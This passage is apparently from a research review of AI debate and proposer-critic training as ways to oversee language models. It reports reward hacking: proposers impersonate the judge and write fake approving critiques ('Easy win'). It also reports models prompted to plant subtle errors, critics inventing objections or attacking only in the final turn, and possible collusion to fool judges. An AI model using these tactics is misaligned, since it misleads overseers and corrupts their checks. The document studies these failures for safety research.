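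This overconfidence wouldn't necessarily lead a model to choose the wrong side. If a model overestimates its chances by 30 points on either side, the difference between the two sides stays the same, so the same side still looks better. Prasad and Nguyen asked each model only about its own side, and only after it had written a speech for it. A model that compared both sides beforehand might do better.

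They also couldn't check whether the more confident debater tended to win, because the AI judges on their panel disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their verdicts on an identical debate. The panel favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time, so a model that noticed this could have gained a lot by choosing that side.

Models' confidence rose less, from 67.0 to 70.1, when they were asked to consider why their opponent might win. Debaters' confidence therefore seems to rise partly because they think mostly about their own case. This is a reason to prefer predictions from a model that isn't taking part in the debate, as in Roger's proposal for distilled debate.

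### Does defending a side change what a debater believes?

Being assigned a side to argue shifts people's beliefs towards it, at least a little. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. The organisers assigned sides at random, and the debaters knew this, so they had no reason to treat their side as a hint about the truth. They had 15 minutes to prepare and couldn't look anything up.

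Just before each debate, Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British people surveyed saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters could win money for accurate answers.

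Before they knew their sides, the two groups of debaters gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, the groups were seven percentage points apart, each leaning towards the facts that suited its side. They also differed by six points on how likely their side was to win in the other rooms, where their own skill couldn't affect the result. An hour of debate didn't clearly change either gap, although debaters had learned new arguments for the other side. Most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day.

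Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. More experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs about half as much as the others, but were just as biased about their side's chances. The bias seems to arise partly because debaters thought of more arguments for their own side and didn't allow for this when judging the case. This accounted for an estimated 44% of the gap in confidence, but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs.

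Schwardmann and colleagues also found weak evidence that believing your side helps you argue for it. Debaters whose beliefs at the start of the tournament matched their assigned side scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. Because sides were assigned at random, this comparison is cleaner than the one Carro and colleagues could make.

If models behave the same way, their beliefs during a debate may differ from those measured beforehand. A model assigned to defend the wrong answer might come to believe it, and would then no longer be lying in Carro and colleagues' sense.

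The closest test in a model used essays instead of a debate. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him, with instructions to ignore the essay. Its ratings moved strongly towards the side it had just argued. Ratings after the two kinds of essay differed by 1.8 standard deviations when the researchers assigned the side, and by 2.3 when they told GPT-4o that it was free to choose but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. Lehr and colleagues compare this increase to what happens in people, who change their minds more when they think they chose what to argue.

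In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first of these experiments and added runs in which the user supplied the essay. The ratings shifted in those runs too, so GPT-4o didn't have to write the argument to be influenced by it. Their experiment doesn't directly explain why offering a choice made the shift larger, but they note that small changes to a prompt often have large and unexpected effects on a model's output.

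A debater also reads its opponent's arguments, which may move it toward the opponent's side. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models try to convince each other about moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. These figures combine the effect of making an argument with the effect of reading one. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) had two copies of a model argue in front of a third, but measured whether the third changed its position.

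None of these experiments assigned a model a random side on a factual question and then checked whether its own answer had changed. Researchers could easily test this by asking the question again after the model had written its argument, and comparing its answer with that of a copy that had only read the argument. Any change might last only as long as the conversation, since a fresh copy of the model would start from the original answer. Training on debates could make the change permanent, but these experiments did not change the models' weights.

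## Does training models to win debates make their answers more correct?

Roger wanted to know whether a model trained to persuade, and free to choose its answer, would keep defending what it believes or learn to defend whichever answer is easiest to make persuasive. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this, because the models that switched sides to suit a judge were instructed to win but not trained to. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did train models to win, but they couldn't choose their side, so it doesn't answer his question either.

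Training a proposer against a critic answers part of Roger's question, because the proposer writes its own solution and training can move it towards a different answer if that answer would convince the judge more often. Such training might make the proposer's answers more accurate. It might also make the proposer report what it believes, and keep doing so on questions whose answers nobody can check. Recent experiments give fairly good evidence of greater accuracy, a little evidence about whether the proposer reports what it believes, and almost none about questions that nobody can check.

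### How a proposer learns which answer to give

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed. The proposer reasoned in private, then wrote a solution for the judge that ended in a final answer. The critic then argued that the answer was wrong, within a limit of 50 to 150 words that varied by run. The judge gave eight verdicts. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

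To train the proposer, the researchers sampled several solutions to the same problem, which could have different final answers, and collected verdicts on each. If a wrong answer regularly received better verdicts than the right one, training would make the proposer more likely to give the wrong answer, which is the outcome Roger worried about.

The researchers compared debate training with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge read the solution without any critique, which is in effect open consultancy with training. In the other, the reward came from the reference answers, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge's verdicts could achieve. They trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half.

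### Accuracy with and without a critic

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Stayed about level |
| Reference answers | 77.3% | Stayed about level |

Adding a critic therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the judge's verdicts and the reference answers:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%$$

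A two-point difference is small. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled four runs with a critic, which used different word limits and prompts, and three runs without a critic. Only one run used the reference answers.

Performance after the peak probably matters more. The researchers found each peak by checking answers against the references. A developer with no reference answers wouldn't know when to stop, and would probably train a lone proposer past its best point. Debate took longer to peak, partly because half of the training went to the critic, but training past the peak did much less harm than it did with a lone proposer.

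### Why accuracy fell without a critic

Early in training, a judge can catch many wrong answers, so solving more problems is a good way to earn more reward. Later, the proposer finds ways to win the judge over that work about equally well for right and wrong answers. This is called reward hacking. The following invented numbers show how the reward can rise while accuracy falls:

| Stage of training | Answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward |
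|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 85% | 30% | 0.69 |
| Late | 65% | 98% | 90% | 0.95 |

The correct-side advantage drops from 55 points to 8, so the proposer has little left to gain from careful mathematics.

The transcripts fit this explanation. After 30% of the training, about 90% of the lone proposer's solutions included passages where it pretended to be the judge or a critic. After 60%, nearly all of them did. During the same training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

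One problem concerned a secretary's in-tray. During the day, the boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The proposer reasoned that each of the first seven letters might or might not still be in the pile, and answered $2^7$, or 128. It had assumed that letter 9 would arrive straight after lunch and come first. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities, so the correct total is

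$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704$$

After reaching the answer 128, the proposer wrote an imaginary critic's report that found no flaws, described how easily the judge would follow the argument, and added "Easy win." The judge called the reasoning sound and accepted the answer.

Tricks like this carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the data, the model trained on reference answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while the lone proposer's gains in reward carried over better. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. They don't explain in detail when hacking becomes dominant or why a critic limits it. They report that proposers trained with a critic still took shortcuts but didn't go as far as impersonating the judge.

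Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the proposer to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and didn't stop the later decline. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the better one led to even faster hacking, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. On QuALITY, most of the benefit of debate came from reading two independent cases side by side, but that evidently isn't enough here, perhaps because both solutions come from the same model and may use the same tricks.

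The standard judge could solve about two-thirds of these problems without help. To make it depend more on the exchange, Kenton and colleagues switched off its reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. A lone proposer trained with this weaker judge began hacking sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and a critic but no reply. The reply made no difference with the standard judge. These results are better evidence for debate than the two-point gain, because they suggest that the exchange can make up for some of the ability a judge lacks.

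### What happened when proposers had orders to be wrong?

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues prompted the proposer to deceive the judge by first solving the problem correctly in private, then planting a subtle error that changed the final answer and making everything else look rigorous. The reward still depended only on convincing the judge.

At first the proposer mostly followed the instruction to mislead, and its accuracy was far below normal. Its deceptions were often clumsy, with unexplained leaps or final answers that its own working didn't support. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Over the course of training, the proposer stopped following the instruction and simply solved the problems. Its accuracy recovered to about the same peak as with the ordinary prompt, with or without a critic. When the judge was weakened and the critic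 was also told to mislead, the proposer still became about as accurate as in ordinary debate.

This is the result in the study closest to Roger's question. The prompt told the model to find the right answer and then defend a different one, but training with a reward for persuasion alone led it to defend the right one again. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error. In the earlier notation, $p_T$ was larger than $p_F$ for these problems, this judge and the lies this model could tell at the time.

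Correct answers didn't always keep their advantage. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer spent about the first fifth of training learning to ignore the instruction and return to correct answers, because these received higher rewards. It then learned to hack the judge, as other proposers without a critic did, and drifted away from correct answers once they no longer received higher rewards.

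Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test because they only prompted the model to behave badly and left misbehaviour acquired through training for later work. The proposer faced no penalty for ignoring its instructions, whereas Roger had suggested adding a small bonus for false answers. The proposer also gave some correct answers from the start, which training could then reinforce. A model with a settled aim of misleading people might never try correct answers, or might give them only until training ended.

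### How answers can improve while the judge gets worse

Other researchers ran a smaller experiment of the same kind in 2026. The proposer and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker open model. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions.

The proposer became more accurate under every kind of training. Its accuracy after debate training fell between the results of training with the judge alone and training on reference answers, as the researchers had predicted. When another copy of Qwen acted as judge, the methods did not clearly differ, because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly. The published curves come from a single run of each method, and the researchers had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the lone proposer. Kenton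 and colleagues think that Qwen had largely mastered these problems before training, and that this led the researchers to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly a page of text.

In the longer debates with the Llama judge, verdicts got much worse after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to call every solution wrong, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising.

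This is possible because the training compared eight attempts at each problem and rewarded each attempt relative to their average. Suppose half of the attempts are right, and the judge accepts 40% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.25, so right answers score 0.15 above it on average and wrong answers 0.15 below, even though the judge rejects most of both. A critic that lowers every score by the same amount has no effect on the proposer's training. The training requires a gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, and a judge that rejects most answers can preserve that gap better than one that accepts most of them.

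The lone proposer in this experiment didn't show the decline that Kenton and colleagues saw. The runs may have been too short for it to learn the judge's weaknesses, or the different models and easier problems may explain why the results differ.

### Does the critic have to improve along with the proposer?

Irving and colleagues expected debaters to improve by competing against each other. If an untrained critic works just as well, that competition may be unnecessary.

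In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this without changing any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution. A longer version added 20 replies to every critique, for a total of more than 50,000 texts per question at a cost of about $500. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

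With all of these scores in hand, the researchers could calculate what a stronger proposer would have chosen. Imagine drawing $n$ solutions at random from a pool of $N$, with repeats allowed, and submitting the one the judge likes best. If $r$ is a solution's rank, with $r=N$ for the judge's favourite, the chance of submitting it is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

In a pool of 50, the favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen when $n$ is 1, 18% when $n$ is 10 and 33% when $n$ is 20. The researchers could strengthen the critic separately in the same way, by favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's opinion of a solution.

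The 28 questions came from programming contests, formal proofs and the visual grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and Sonnet had answered each correctly in no more than 60% of its attempts. Without a critic, selecting what the judge liked raised accuracy by about 20 points on the grid puzzles but lowered it on the programs and proofs. Adding a critic counteracted that decline. Adding a reply to the critic raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Some of the gain could have come from writing more text, so the researchers gave a lone proposer an equally large thinking budget. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

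Making the critic stronger had almost no effect on the proposer's accuracy. Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider this settled, because accuracy on some tasks was already close to its ceiling and the estimates became noisier as selection became stricter. A quick follow-up analysis suggested that much of a critic's value came from averaging the judge's scores over many critiques of the same solution. Selecting the most damaging critiques added little, except when the solutions were programs and the proposer could reply.

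The stronger critic did help on about half of the programming questions, usually where it could only just work out an input that made the program fail. One program used a made-up formula for how long a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. A weak critique tried several small cases and concluded each time that the formula happened to work. A stronger critique pointed to a centre with two neighbours, where the formula gives 6 steps, and claimed the correct value was 4. This fully convinced the judge. The correct value is 5, so the stronger critique was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong.

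Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In preliminary runs, fixed critics gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic and proposer together. The two findings may be compatible, because selecting the best of 20 solutions applies mild pressure to one question at a time, while a proposer trained with reinforcement learning can learn a trick that works on every question. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to fool it. But Kenton and colleagues devote only a sentence to their runs with fixed critics, so nobody has yet tested this explanation properly.

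### Players that choose whatever wins

Experiments with images are a simpler way to study debates in which players choose their answers, because a program can search for the best possible play. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine wrong digits succeeded. The honest player won 88.9% of games with six pixels and 85.2% with four. On roughly those shares of images, a player who could choose any digit and had perfect foresight would have had no better option than the truth. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit at the start, the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

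Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels with ink, so an honest player defending a 5 couldn't disprove an 8 by showing the judge the blank space where an 8 would have had a line.

In 2026, other researchers built a version in which the first player chooses its own answer. The images are digits, items of clothing or small photographs, each in an original and an altered form. The judge sees four squares from a grid of 36. The player names whichever answer it can get the judge to rate highest. In consultancy, the player reveals all four squares, while in debate an opponent reveals two of them. The researchers also varied the players' skill, from choosing squares at random to searching perfectly.

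With a fixed judge, a lone player (a consultant) gave less accurate answers as its skill increased. Accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points between random and perfect play, depending on the images. When the player had an opponent, accuracy hardly changed as skill increased, and at full skill debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than consultancy. This fits Roger's argument that a consultant stays honest partly because it can't predict the judge's quirks, since a player that could predict them perfectly exploited them.

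However, debate beat a player with no skill by less than three points at best. That player names the answer the judge would favour on average across all possible selections of squares. The opponent seems to have stopped the player from exploiting the judge but not to have brought out much better evidence. When the researchers trained the judge on the players' actual choices and let it see which answer the player had named, a lone player was right about 94% of the time on digits, and no form of debate did meaningfully better. An opponent may therefore be less useful once the judge has learned to resist manipulation. However, training such a judge requires correct answers, which supervisors of advanced AI may not have.

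The same project shows a drawback of letting both debaters choose freely, as in the "fully open" debate that Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024. When both players named the same digit, neither gained anything by revealing useful squares. A judge who saw only the squares identified the digit about 58% of the time, roughly as often as with random squares, although the first player's answer was right 88% to 94% of the time. The researchers recommend that the opponent name its answer only after both players have revealed their squares.

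### Did the models report what they believed?

The players in the image games choose whatever wins and have no beliefs to report. Their answers are usually correct because correct answers usually win. A trained language model could give accurate answers for the same reason, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is being honest.

Suppose a model's private conclusion is right on a share $s$ of problems, and its solution gives that conclusion in a share $h$ of cases. A model that swaps its conclusion for another number will almost never hit on the right answer by accident, so if it swaps equally often on easy and hard problems,

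$$\text{accuracy}\approx s\times h$$

An accuracy of 72% could mean that the model is right 72% of the time and always reports its conclusion, or that it is right 80% of the time and fails to report its conclusion in one case out of ten. The accuracy of the proposer trained with a critic rose from slightly below 67% to 74.7%, but the proposer may have become better at mathematics, as the model trained on reference answers did, rather than more likely to report its conclusions.

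The lone proposer's decline is just as hard to interpret. Nothing in its solution to the problem about the letters suggests that it knew the answer was 704. It may have made an honest mistake and then oversold it. To find out, researchers could compare the answer reached in its private reasoning with the one in its written solution throughout training, or give the trained model the same problem with no judge to persuade. Kenton and colleagues scored the written answers against the reference answers, which can't show whether the model became careless or learned to lie.

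The exception is the proposers told to give answers they had concluded were wrong, because training brought their answers back in line with their conclusions. This is evidence that rewarding persuasion can make a model report what it has worked out, at least when it has no other reason to hide it.

A debater that reports its beliefs also admits when it is uncertain. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward debaters for admitting that they don't know, if they can defend that admission against an opponent. Kenton and colleagues' prompt told the proposer that every problem was solvable, and a solution with no final answer incurred a penalty. A proposer that was only 40% sure of its best answer had to present it as correct, and did better if it sounded certain.

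Kenton and colleagues say that their project mainly aims to avoid rewarding bad behaviour by mistake, rather than to produce honesty. For example, a coding model that earns a high reward by altering the tests of its own program might learn more generally that the ends justify the means. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters try as hard as they can to win. Copies of a model that was already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so debate training is a poor way to get the truth from a model that already conceals it.

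### What if nobody can check the answer?

Kenton and colleagues consider whether their results extend to subjective questions the most critical open question about their work. They chose mathematics because they could compare every answer with a reference. On subjective questions, they expect a judge to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also warns against assuming that its findings on programs and logic puzzles will transfer to fuzzier tasks.

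Results on mathematics problems may not extend to questions without definite answers. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem contains a definite error that a critic can point to, and a judge can often confirm it in a few lines. But when the question is whether a research plan is promising, a critic can raise reasonable objections to good and bad plans alike, and the judge has to decide how much they matter. The two may then get similar scores, leaving the proposer little to learn from. The experiment with the weakened judge doesn't settle this, because its problems still had definite answers, even though the judge lacked the means to work through them.

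Failures in training would also be hard to notice. The lone proposer's reward kept climbing while its answers got worse, and the decline was visible only by checking against the references. For tasks without references, Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models with a small judge and measuring progress with a much more capable judge that takes no part in the training. This could show whether a proposer was exploiting weaknesses that only the small judge has, but it would miss any weakness that both judges share, such as a bias toward confident language. Researchers could estimate how serious that problem is by trying the method on mathematics first and counting how many of the wrong solutions that fool the small judge also fool the more capable one.

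## What does a critic do when the answer it attacks is right?

Rewarding a critic for making the proposer lose creates a conflict whenever the proposer is right. In the mathematics debates run by Kenton and colleagues, the critic earned the share of the judge's eight verdicts that went against the solution. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution with probability $c_0$ if the critic confirms it and $c$ if the critic objects. Objecting then changes the critic's average reward by

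$$(1-c)-(1-c_0)=c_0-c$$

An objection that changes just one verdict in eight earns the critic 0.125, and admitting that the solution is right never earns it more than staying silent. This is true whether or not the critic knows the solution is right. Because its side is fixed, the critic can use its knowledge only to pick a better objection. If a debater can choose its side and true answers are easier to defend, knowing more gives it more reason to choose the true side.

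The conflict also comes up more often as training makes the proposer more accurate. At the proposer's peak, about 75% of its solutions are right, and the critic still earns more by attacking all of them. Doing so puts the critic on the wrong side about three-quarters of the time, compared with half for a debater whose answer is assigned at random.

### Critics learn not to concede

In their default prompt, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. If the solution was right, the critic was to confirm it and stop. They also tried a prompt that matched the reward, in which they told the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution. If the critic couldn't find an error, it was to point the judge to the part most in need of checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct.

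Critics often conceded early in training and rarely did so later, whichever prompt they had. An honest critic would have conceded more often over time, because the proposer was getting more problems right.

Some of the trained critics' objections correctly pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. Others complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and these occasionally won a few verdicts but rarely a majority. The judge was supposed to rule only on the final answer, which can be right even when the solution skips a step. A true objection can still mislead the judge, because once it has seen a real flaw, it can no longer rely on the proposer's working and may have to solve the problem itself.

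With the weakened judge, critics invented errors much more often, and the judge was easily swayed. When the prompts also told both players to mislead, the proposer learned to ignore this instruction during training, but the critic kept inventing errors throughout. This is probably because the proposer could win more often by switching to the truth, while a critic facing a correct solution had no true answer to switch to.

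It's less clear whether the critics knew that the solutions they attacked were correct. Each critic reasoned in private before writing its objection, so researchers could check whether it had concluded that the solution was right. Without that check, they can't rule out that some of the objections were mistakes.

### Can a critic get the judge to accept the truth?

Kenton and colleagues noticed that the critic's reward levelled off early and wanted to know whether the model could do better. They took solutions from a fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only the critic, this time using the reference answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do so. A second critic had to lead the judge to the correct verdict by defending right solutions and refuting wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

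The second critic had nothing to gain from attacking a correct solution, so the conflict described above can't explain its slow progress. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge stuck too closely to its first assessment.

A stubborn judge wastes much of what a critic knows. Suppose the judge alone is right about 70% of solutions, the critic is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. The critic is right and the judge wrong on 27% of solutions, and the reverse is true on 7%. If the judge adopts the critic's view in 30% of these disagreements, its accuracy is

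$$0.70+0.3\,(0.27-0.07)=0.76$$

A critic that was always right would raise this to only 79%. Such a critic would gain more by learning what persuades this judge than by learning more mathematics.

The two rewards measure different things, so their learning curves aren't strictly comparable. The test also shows only that the model can learn to recognise correct solutions when it has labels. The critics in the main debates had no labels and may not have learned this.

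### Judges that reject more and more correct answers

In the smaller experiment with Qwen debaters and a Llama judge, the critic learned to condemn every solution. It relied on harsh but unfounded criticism, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions while the proposer kept improving. In the longer debates, the critic learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack only in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, another copy of Qwen, also began rejecting more correct solutions, but the increase was slower and smaller.

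The researchers blame the rules of the debate and expect similar behaviour from other models and tasks. The critic gained only when the answer was rejected, and it spoke last. Critics also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main debates, but the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Speaking last therefore isn't enough by itself to make a judge much less accurate, though that judge was more capable than Llama and the critics were limited to 150 words.

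The researchers suggest that a dishonest critic may be acceptable if people want only a better proposer. The proposer can keep learning as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones, but that signal can become very faint. For example, the critic might drive acceptance down to 3% for right solutions and 1% for wrong ones. If the proposer then makes eight attempts at a problem, half of them right, and the judge gives one verdict on each, about 85% of the time the judge rejects all eight and the proposer learns nothing from that problem.

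Unreliable verdicts are a bigger problem if people also use them after training. In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, a research paper has to pass several debates before anyone uses it, and a critic that can defeat any paper would make this check worthless. Training the critic could also harm the proposer. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles, so they trained the same weights to produce solutions and to attack correct ones. They acknowledge that the two roles may interfere, and they leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

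### What if the critic can agree?

Elasky and colleagues let the critic read the proposer's solution and decide whether to agree with it, instead of requiring it to attack. The critic then defended its decision for two rounds. The researchers told both models in the prompt that they could win together if the solution was right and the critic agreed, and that the critic would lose if it rejected a correct solution. The study did not train the models, so these instructions were the only incentive.

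The main tests used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The last two columns of the table give the wrong solutions that the judge accepted, as a share of all questions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Wrongly accepted after consultancy | Wrongly accepted after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programs | 74% / 65% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
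| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programs | 68% / 59% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65% / 52% | 13.3% | 14.9% |

These critics rarely attacked correct solutions. Based on the published counts, four of the five objected to 1% to 5% of them, while the weakest critic, Qwen3.5-35B, objected to 16%. The critics made the opposite mistake much more often, approving 22% to 53% of the wrong solutions. In most of these wrongful approvals that Elasky and colleagues examined, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the solution only against that framing.

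False objections were more common for programs than for puzzles. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand but left out the lowering of a counter after each step, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated the calculation. Since the critic stood to lose by rejecting a correct solution, the false objection looks like a mistake rather than a trick. A faulty calculation can seem plausible to a judge that can't run the program, whereas a made-up rule for a puzzle has to fit several examples that everyone can see.

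### Debate helps when the critic knows more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate beat consultancy only in the first three pairings in the table, where the critic was clearly better at classifying solutions than a judge that read them without arguments. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the last pairing it was less than a point better.

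All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them. They solved 60% to 74% of problems but scored 76% to 91% at classifying solutions. Two of them still gave their judges no help, so this advantage wasn't enough on its own. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judge probably gained by adopting the critic's opinion.

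To test this, Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with a stronger one, Qwen3.5-122B, and had it read the same debates. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to about three, because the judge's score after consultancy rose from 69 to 81 out of 100 while its score after debate hardly changed, from 83 to 84. The critic's ability seems to limit what the judge can learn from this kind of debate. Giving the judge a simpler prompt also cut the original 14-point lead to seven, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate.

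Five pairings is a small sample, and later tests on difficult mathematics problems make the benefit of debate less clear. The gpt-oss judge scored 75 after debate and 68 after consultancy, which counts as a success for debate. But it also scored 75 when it read the solution with no arguments. The consultant's defence had lowered the judge's score, and adding the critic only brought it back to 75.

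Sometimes it isn't clear which answers are right. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate had done worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. They traced an especially bad result on one programming benchmark to vague instructions and faulty tests. One problem asked for a series of dates including the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, but the tests required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed, so all three counted as wrong. They reviewed the benchmark and found at least one flaw in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. If an experiment used faulty tests like these to label answers, it would penalise a critic for agreeing with a sensible solution that the tests had rejected and reward it for condemning one.

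### Is this still a debate?

In a comment under Elasky and colleagues' post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge helped by another model's notes. The commenter argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test models that compete with each other. Testing a critic that sincerely tries to classify solutions tells us little about how a critic would behave if it were trying to mislead the judge.

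Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates weren't adversarial. They said they wanted to train models both in adversarial debates and in debates where the critic may agree, and they outlined a reward for the second kind. If the models disagree, the judge's choice determines who gains and who loses. If they agree, both lose when they are wrong and receive nothing when they are right.

The reply doesn't give amounts, but suppose the winner of a disagreement gains one point and the loser loses one. If the solution is right, a critic that agrees gets zero. A critic that objects wins with probability $1-c$ and loses with probability $c$, so its average reward is

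$$(1-c)-c=1-2c$$

When the proposer is right, the critic does better by agreeing only if the judge sides with the proposer in more than half of disputes. If the judge does so only 40% of the time, objecting is worth 0.2 points on average, so the critic still has a reason to attack a right answer. The scheme also relies on the judge to notice, without help from either model, when both are wrong. Two copies of a model are likely to share mistakes, and copies trying to mislead the judge could agree on a wrong answer.

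The commenter also worried that the scores favoured debate. Consultancy judges tend to accept most solutions, and the original score penalises lopsided verdicts even when they are no less informative. When Elasky and colleagues recalculated their results using a measure equal to the correct-side advantage, debate still did significantly better in all five pairings it had helped, including two in mathematics. The accuracy figures in their reply imply that debate raised the correct-side advantage by between 12 and 29 percentage points.

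A critic can be useful even if it never agrees. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, and adding one still made the selected programs and proofs more accurate. But a critic that must always object can also lose the judge's trust. Arcadia's critics could not reason privately, so they often listed several nonexistent flaws before finding a real one. Arcadia suspects that the judge had stopped trusting them by then.

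### How could training discourage false objections?

Kenton and colleagues' main remedy was a word limit. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. They then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to how far it went over. Accuracy was similar with all three limits, though critics allowed 150 words became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

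A word limit makes false objections less effective, but the critic still has a reason to make them. The limit also hinders honest critics, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it, and they hope better rules or stronger judges will eventually allow longer arguments.

The researchers who used the Llama judge suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is false. This would change the critic's incentive directly, but only if the judge can recognise false objections. Suppose a false objection adds 0.1 to the critic's reward before any penalty, and the judge recognises it 20% of the time. The penalty then has to exceed 0.5 for the objection to lower the critic's expected reward. If the judge also mistakes 10% of sound objections for false ones, a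 penalty of 0.5 lowers an honest critic's reward by an average of 0.05 for each real error it points out. A proposer trained to win would presumably call every objection false, which would make the judge's task harder.

The Llama researchers also suggest having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. This would prevent a critic from saving its attack for a turn that the proposer can't answer, but wouldn't give it any reason to admit that a solution is right. When Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer the last word with the weakened judge, accuracy improved, but the proposer's replies became more forceful and accusatory. The Llama researchers haven't tested either of their suggestions, and don't know whether such fixes would make debate robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

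Rewarding agreement addresses the problem more directly, but there is little evidence on how well it works in training. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, which did no better than training with the judge alone. They give no details, so it's hard to tell whether the idea failed or just their version of it. Elasky and colleagues haven't yet trained models with their proposed reward.

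Another approach is to score the second player on its accuracy instead of on whether it wins. Guan and Hou did this in their version of the prover-estimator game. Their estimator gave each subclaim a probability $p$ of being true, and they trained it to minimise

$$(y-p)^2$$

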